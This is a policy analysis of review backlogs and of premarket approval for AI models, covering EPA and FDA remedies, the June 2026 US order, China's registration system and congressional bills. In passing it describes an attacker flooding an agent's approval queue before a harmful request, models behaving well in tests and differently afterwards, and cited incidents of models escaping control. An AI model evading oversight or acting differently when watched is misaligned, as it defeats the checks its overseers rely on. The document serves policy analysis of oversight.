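Reviewers who fall behind can charge fees, approve late cases automatically, sort cases by difficulty (triage), or let software do the reviewing. An example shows how differently these behave as the work grows. Suppose that officials have the budget for 500 full reviews a year, that they never make a mistake in a full review, and that one application in ten is for a harmful product. The remedies work as follows:

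- Each application beyond the 500th brings in a fee worth a quarter of a review.
- Under automatic approval, any application that officials cannot reach in time goes through.
- In triage, officials screen every application, which takes a tenth of the time of a full review. The screening clears half of them, including 10% of the harmful ones.
- Software reviews everything and misses 11% of the harmful products, the classifier's rate in the tester study.

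| Remedy | Result with 550 applications | Result with 1,100 applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 waiting | 600 waiting |
| Fees | About 38 waiting | 450 waiting |
| Automatic approval | 5 harmful products approved | 60 harmful products approved |
| Triage | 5 or 6 harmful products approved | 11 harmful products approved, 160 waiting |
| Automated review | 6 harmful products approved | 12 harmful products approved |

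Fees fail in this example only because they are too low. If each fee covered the full cost of a review, capacity would grow with demand, and nobody would be left waiting once the new reviewers had been trained. Drug fees come fairly close to this. A company pays more than $4 million for an application with clinical data, and by 2018 fees covered about 80% of the salaries of the FDA's drug reviewers.

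The EPA may charge fees to recover up to a quarter of the cost of running the chemicals law, but GAO reports that its 2018 fees brought in only about 13% of estimated costs, and the agency itself called that estimate artificially low. According to EDF, the EPA must also refund the fee when it misses the 90-day deadline, so falling behind reduces the income it needs to catch up. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that the agency's authority to charge any fees lasts only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

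Higher fees can also shorten a queue by discouraging companies from applying. In October 2018 the EPA raised its fee for a standard notice from $2,500 to $16,000, and over the following year the number of notices fell by half. Other factors, such as the long waits, may have caused some of that fall. When a company decides not to submit a chemical, the backlog is smaller, but nobody benefits from the chemical.

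Automatic approval avoids delay by skipping the check when time runs out, as happened with American drugs before 1962 and new chemicals before 2016. The table shows why this scales badly. Every application beyond the reviewers' capacity goes through unseen, so the gate changes from default-deny to default-allow when it is busiest. Applicants with weak evidence benefit from a crowded queue, and an attacker who controlled an agent could create one by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one. Automatic approval therefore makes sense only where default-allow would have been acceptable anyway. The FDA's targets for drugs are safer because they require the agency to answer but don't approve a drug if it answers late.

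Triage can achieve a lot when most cases are easy. In 2022 the EPA introduced standard reviews for chemicals used in biofuels and for metal oxides used in batteries, so that its scientists would not have to start afresh with each one. In spring 2025 it set up a special team for low-volume exemptions, which cover chemicals made in amounts of up to 10,000 kilograms a year. The EPA (2025) reported that the team raised the number of risk assessments for these chemicals from 15 a month to 53 with existing resources, partly by grouping similar cases.

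The agency's other figures show that much of the team's success came from moving effort away from other cases. According to a later version of the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency assessed only 18 chemicals under full notices during April and May, the two months of the special effort. It had averaged about 16 a month over the previous half-year. In June it assessed only two exemptions. Counting all risk assessments, including revisions, output still rose by about 16%, from 43 a month between October and March to about 50 a month between April and July.

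Giving priority to favoured industries does even less for the queue as a whole. The EPA (2025) announced priority for new chemicals for data centres submitted from 29 September 2025. If the number of reviewers stays the same, moving some cases forward makes others wait longer without reducing the backlog, though this may be worthwhile if the favoured chemicals are more valuable.

Automated review is the only remedy here whose capacity grows automatically with the number of agents, because each new agent can come with its own classifier for a little extra computing. Its mistakes also grow with use. At a miss rate of 11%, 11 of every hundred dangerous attempts get through, and ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many failures. Automated review also depends on having the facts. Auto mode is given the command it has to judge, whereas the EPA's assessors often had no test results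 for the chemical they were reviewing. Software could check a notice for missing information on arrival, and might prevent some of the revisions that EDF complains about, but it cannot supply toxicity data that nobody has collected.

The remedies can also work together. A classifier could decide the routine commands and send a person only the few that would do lasting damage, so that a programmer who now sees 100 prompts a day would see two. People might then give those two the attention they seem to give to plans. But fewer prompts may not be enough, because the testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. The prompts would also have to be clearer, for instance by stating which data the command would delete and whether a backup exists.

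### Testing whether a remedy scales

Rubber-stamping also shortens queues, so a shorter queue is not enough to show that a remedy works. To test a remedy, researchers would have to raise the workload and measure delay, wrongful permits and wrongful blocks together.

For agents, researchers could repeat the tester study with programmers working on copies of their own projects. Each programmer would be randomly assigned 10, 50 or 200 prompts a day, with several dangerous commands planted at random points. One group would review everything, a second would rely on the classifier, and a third would see only what the classifier passed on. Random placement would separate the effect of fatigue from differences between people. With 1,000 planted commands in each group, the researchers could measure a catch rate near 90% to within about two percentage points. If the third group caught 95% at every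 workload and refused no more harmless commands than the others, that arrangement would scale. If its catch rate fell as prompts increased, the researchers would at least know how many prompts a day a person can handle.

A regulator can run a slower version of the same test. Every year the EPA could choose 40 completed cases at random, half from its busiest months and half from its quietest, and have outside scientists review them with no deadline and without knowing the original finding. If a remedy doubled the number of decisions and the outside scientists still agreed with nine in ten, it would have added real capacity. If agreement fell to six in ten, and most of the disputed cases were approvals from the busy months, the agency would only have reduced delays by rubber-stamping cases.

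## Should AI models need approval before release?

If a country keeps a list of approved AI models, every new model is unlisted at first. The default rule for unlisted models determines whether the developer can release it immediately or has to wait for a decision. Campaigners and politicians who want developers to wait often call for "an FDA for AI". Daniel Carpenter, who studied the effects of the FDA's deadlines on drug safety, has examined how well that comparison holds.

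### Testing plus a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a combination of two powers. The regulator can require a company to test its product, and can use the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Many rules include only the first power. For example, a 2023 US executive order required developers to report some test results on powerful AI models, but did not let officials reject a model because of those results.

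The two powers work better together. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than a company would ask of itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would, and by methods the regulator accepts. A drug company also earns most of its profit from its newest products, so it wants officials to trust it when it next applies for approval, even if its current products are already on the market. AI developers also depend heavily on their newest models, so this incentive would probably apply to them too.

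Carpenter and Ezell are less confident about the conditions that make approval work for medicines. They compare those conditions with the ones for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

| What a regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A product it can identify | A specific molecule | A model that other people can retrain or connect to new tools |
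| Companies it can find | Known companies that apply for patents and run trials | A few known developers, but many companies that adapt and run their models |
| Tests for known harms | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| A view of the testing | Registered trials involving hospitals and outside scientists | Tests that developers mostly run in private |
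| A way to detect secret development | Insurers and doctors who deal mainly in approved drugs | Computing suppliers that may notice large training runs but could miss small ones |

### Why AI models fit badly

Patients who take an approved drug get the same molecule as the patients in its trials, so officials can combine evidence from thousands of people. But a company that fine-tunes an approved AI model, or connects it to new tools, may change what it can do. In the protein-model experiments, researchers spent less than $100 on computing to restore a skill missing from the original model, so evidence about the original would not have shown what the altered version could do.

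Drug regulators also know which harms to look for. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, provided that later patients resemble those in the trial. If an AI model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations, the same formula gives the same limit. But attackers will ask questions the testers didn't think of. And at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 100,000 dangerous answers a day.

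AI developers partly address this through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices because their designers had not imagined one. A model might also behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

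Some of the danger from AI models arises before release. A thief could copy a model that fails its tests, and its developer may already be using it internally, whereas a drug that fails its trials can stay on a shelf with little risk that anyone will use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should apply to large training runs, or to the data centres where developers train and store models. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups cited incidents in which models had escaped human control, and asked for mandatory independent testing before developers deploy models, including inside their own companies.

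The damage can also cross borders. If one country refuses a drug and its neighbour approves it, the first country's patients are still mostly protected. Refusing an AI model protects a country much less if attackers can use the model from abroad. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement on minimum standards matters far more for AI than for medicines.

Enforcement is difficult even in established systems. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, they had completed the requirements for only 26 (31%). American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while AI regulators had no comparable workforce.

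### Why approval may still become practical

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. The American food and drug law of 1906 let officials act against drugs already on sale but gave them no general power to block new ones. Congress added premarket review in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, as scientists developed better trials and statistics. Regulators could similarly use registration, incident reports and shared tests for AI models to learn what to measure before they gain the power to refuse approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours serious consideration of approval for frontier models and recommends several preparations before governments introduce it.

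An approval requirement may be easier to enforce if training a frontier model becomes so expensive that only a few companies can afford it, because officials will have fewer companies to watch. Looser foreign rules do not always undermine stricter ones. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States but moved towards the American approach.

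Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the gradual approach has a weakness. Regulators can learn from a series of small accidents, but may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. That is a reason to introduce approval early, but an early regulator would have to make many decisions without good tests, so it might refuse safe models and approve dangerous ones.

The AI Now Institute suggests that drug-style approval fits particular applications best. This approach avoids some of these problems because researchers can, for example, count the tumours that a program misses in scans. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024.

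Approving individual applications is a good way to control errors in a known job, but a poor way to control the underlying model's other skills. A hospital could use an approved program, built on a general model, to read scans while someone else uses the same model to attack the hospital's computers. Testing the program on scans would not reveal that risk.

### A voluntary review in the United States

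The United States has taken a lighter approach for frontier models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, telling officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking and computer-defence skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".

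Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer can choose those partners together, so that operators of hospitals, banks and other important services can prepare their defences. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually gets the model after the partners do. The total delay can therefore exceed 30 days.

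The White House also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officially, a developer may therefore release a model that nobody in government has reviewed.

Earlier plans were stricter. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews, according to the Miami Herald, and the law firm Pillsbury cites reports that drafts included a review period of up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he postponed it after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives.

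This is not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because officials cannot require the tests or refuse the model. It does address part of the problem of unknown harms by focusing on one skill that testers can measure. Keeping the test secret should also make it harder for developers to train models on the answers. But outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold is sensible, and the test is not designed to find dangers unrelated to computer security.

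Companies may have reasons to take part voluntarily. The law firm Steptoe's *President Trump issues executive order on advanced AI review* suggests that participants may face less scrutiny from regulators or sell to the government more quickly. If those advantages became large enough, companies could find it hard to stay out.

### Export controls and Claude Fable

A voluntary review can also become compulsory in practice if officials have another way to stop a model, as they did with export controls in the case of Claude Fable.

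The Cato Institute complained that this was licensing without the usual protections. American export law supports part of that complaint, because Congress has exempted most decisions under the law from public comment requirements and from the main route for challenging agencies in court.

The administration states in the June order that reviews are voluntary and that the order creates no licensing requirement. Both statements can be accurate, but the licensing clause limits only one part of the order and does not remove officials' existing powers under export law. A developer reading only the order would conclude that it could release an unreviewed model, but the Fable episode suggests that it should also consider how officials might respond.

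The episode also shows that a government can sometimes stop a model after release. Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls or rents, so it could withdraw access. A developer that had published the model's weights could not have retrieved the copies. The case for approval before release is stronger for open-weight models because a later order to withdraw one would achieve little.

### China's registration system

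China requires registration before a company can offer many generative AI services to the public. The rules took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Registration usually involves these steps:

1. The company tests its service and prepares a safety assessment.
2. It applies to the provincial office of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration.
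3. Provincial officials examine the documents and test the service.
4. The national regulator makes its own check and, if satisfied, adds the service to a public register.

Technical guidance from February 2024 told companies to measure wrongful blocks as well as wrongful permits. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer, so a model that refused everything would fail. The guidance concentrated on political content, discrimination, privacy and similar risks, so passing is weak evidence of whether a model could help an attacker break into a computer.

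The regulator reported that it had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Another 105 products relied on models that were already registered and went through a simpler local procedure. By the end of March 2025, the number of registered services, not counting those products, had reached 346.

The 2023 rules set no deadline for a decision. Some services were approved quickly. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect, although it had been testing it with a limited group since March. Advisers who prepare applications commonly tell companies to allow several months.

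These numbers show that a large market can develop despite registration. The register lists only successful applicants, so it can't be used to count the useful services that registration prevented.

The rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it. Limiting China's default-deny rule to public services makes the regulated product easier to identify but leaves out dangers that arise before release.

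### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. The bills, none of which is law, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test models | What would happen to a model nobody had reviewed |
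|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Its developer could not release it |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Its developer could generally release it unless the government stepped in |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Its developer would have to allow testing before using or releasing it |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case of default-deny, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Although they support strong regulation and Cato opposes licensing, both think the current system is less voluntary than it looks.

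Schiff's reasons are partly historical. He argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It is closer to default-allow, with independent evaluation to help officials decide when to use their power to block a model. The July 2026 version applied more to developers than to individual models. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Larger developers, with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also had to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. A company could release a model after one audit and replace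 it before the next.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. This addresses the main objection to checking models only at release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions.

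As Hashim and colleagues describe it, SAFE differs from MONITOR in what happens if officials don't respond. Under MONITOR, the model stays off the market, while under SAFE, a developer whose model had been tested and met the standards could apparently release it unless the secretary objected. Congress would need to state the rule clearly, since American drug law before 1962 and chemicals law before 2016 both treated official silence as permission.

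Most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, and several generations of models might appear in that time. The secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost from the start, but until the other measures began, a developer could release a model without the new tests unless the secretary halted it.

Other proposals would also let the government intervene without requiring approval for every model, though the strength of a power to block models depends on the conditions for using it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that combined such a power with a duty of care for AI companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a draft circulated by Anthropic would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

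### Thirty days and the next model

The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30-day review in their release schedules. PBS reported that some people in the industry had expected a longer period.

A 30-day review can delay each release by 30 days without reducing the number of releases. A developer that finishes a model every six weeks can still release one every six weeks if officials start each review immediately. But reviewers have to work on several models at once, and the number depends on how often developers finish them. The table assumes five developers and no waiting before a review starts.

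| Time between each developer's models | Models under a 30-day review at once | Models under a 90-day review at once |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | About 2 | About 5 |
| 6 weeks | About 4 | About 11 |
| 2 weeks | About 11 | About 32 |

An agency with four good testing teams could therefore review one model from each developer every six weeks if each review took 30 days, though with little time to spare. It could not keep up with releases every two weeks, so reviews would start late or become superficial, as happened with chemical reviews in the United States. If a review took 90 days and a developer finished a new model every two weeks, it would have about six successors ready by the time officials approved the first.

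Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often a review finds a serious danger. Suppose a new model would bring the public $10 billion a year more in benefits than the model it replaces. A 30-day delay would then cost the public about $820 million. If a dangerous model would cause $100 billion of damage, and the review catches half of such models, the review is worthwhile when more than about 1.6% of new models are dangerous. A 90-day review that catches no more is worthwhile when more than about 4.9% are dangerous.

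The harm from delaying a model depends on what people can use in the meantime. People waiting for a slightly better chatbot can use the old one for another month, but people waiting for a model that can find a treatment for their disease may have no substitute. Delay is also worse if competitors abroad release similar models without review, because some customers will switch to those models and the review won't protect them.

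### What counts as a new model

Approval before release requires a rule about which updates need another review. If every change to the weights needs one, a developer that fixes a small fault has to wait 30 days to release the fix. But if only models with a new name need review, a developer can avoid it by releasing a major advance as an update under the old name.

Computing power is a more objective measure. Officials could require a review after any training run above a set size, and data-centre records could help verify that size. But fine-tuning can add a dangerous skill with far less computing than the original training. Carpenter and Ezell also mention improvements that leave the weights unchanged, such as surrounding software that lets a model plan its work and use tools.

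The June order instead uses measured skill, at least in computer security, so a small model could be covered if it did well enough on the classified test, and a very large one could be exempt. Skill is a better measure of the danger than size, but somebody has to test an update to find out whether it needs a review. A developer also cannot tell how close its model is to the secret threshold unless officials share their assessment, which the order allows them to do.

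A practical rule could require a quick test of every update and a full review of the few that change the model most. For example, officials might fully review a model that scores 60% on a hacking test, then require another full review if a later version scores at least five percentage points higher. An update that scores 62% could be released immediately, while one that scores 66% would need a full review first. As with the FDA's change control plans, officials would have to compare each update with the last version they fully reviewed, so that small changes could not add up unnoticed.

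Even this rule would miss a new skill that the quick test did not measure. Unlike a medical device, a general-purpose model has no stated purpose to mark the limit, so officials would need to update the test whenever evaluators or users found a new kind of dangerous ability.

### What reviews could reveal

The voluntary reviews in the United States could help settle some of these disagreements if officials recorded who found each serious fault and on which day of the review. They would also record any serious faults that users or outside researchers found in the six months after release.

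Suppose 20 reviewed models turn out to have 40 serious faults, and developers find 25 of them before the government review. If reviewers then found 12 and users found three, the case for compulsory review would be strong. If reviewers found one and users found 14, the review would add delay and very little safety. The dates on which reviewers found faults would also help officials decide how long the review should last. If reviewers found nearly all of them in the first ten days, officials would have little reason to hold models for another 20.

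Officials could get better evidence by randomly assigning models to a ten-day or 30-day review, if their developers agreed. Comparing reviewed models with unreviewed ones would be less useful, because careful companies may be more likely to volunteer. Officials would still need to publish enough about the results for people outside government to check them, while keeping the classified questions secret.

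A separate test could show whether small updates should be exempt. Developers could label 100 updates as minor, and independent evaluators could give each one a full review. If only one update added a dangerous capability, a quick test might be enough for other minor updates. If 20 did, developers' labels would be a poor basis for an exemption.

Officials could use incident records to judge whether release is the right point for a check. If 15 of the next 20 serious incidents involved models that companies had already released, it would be. If 15 involved models not yet released, approval before release would come too late to prevent most of the incidents, and officials would do better to test models before internal use or to supervise training.
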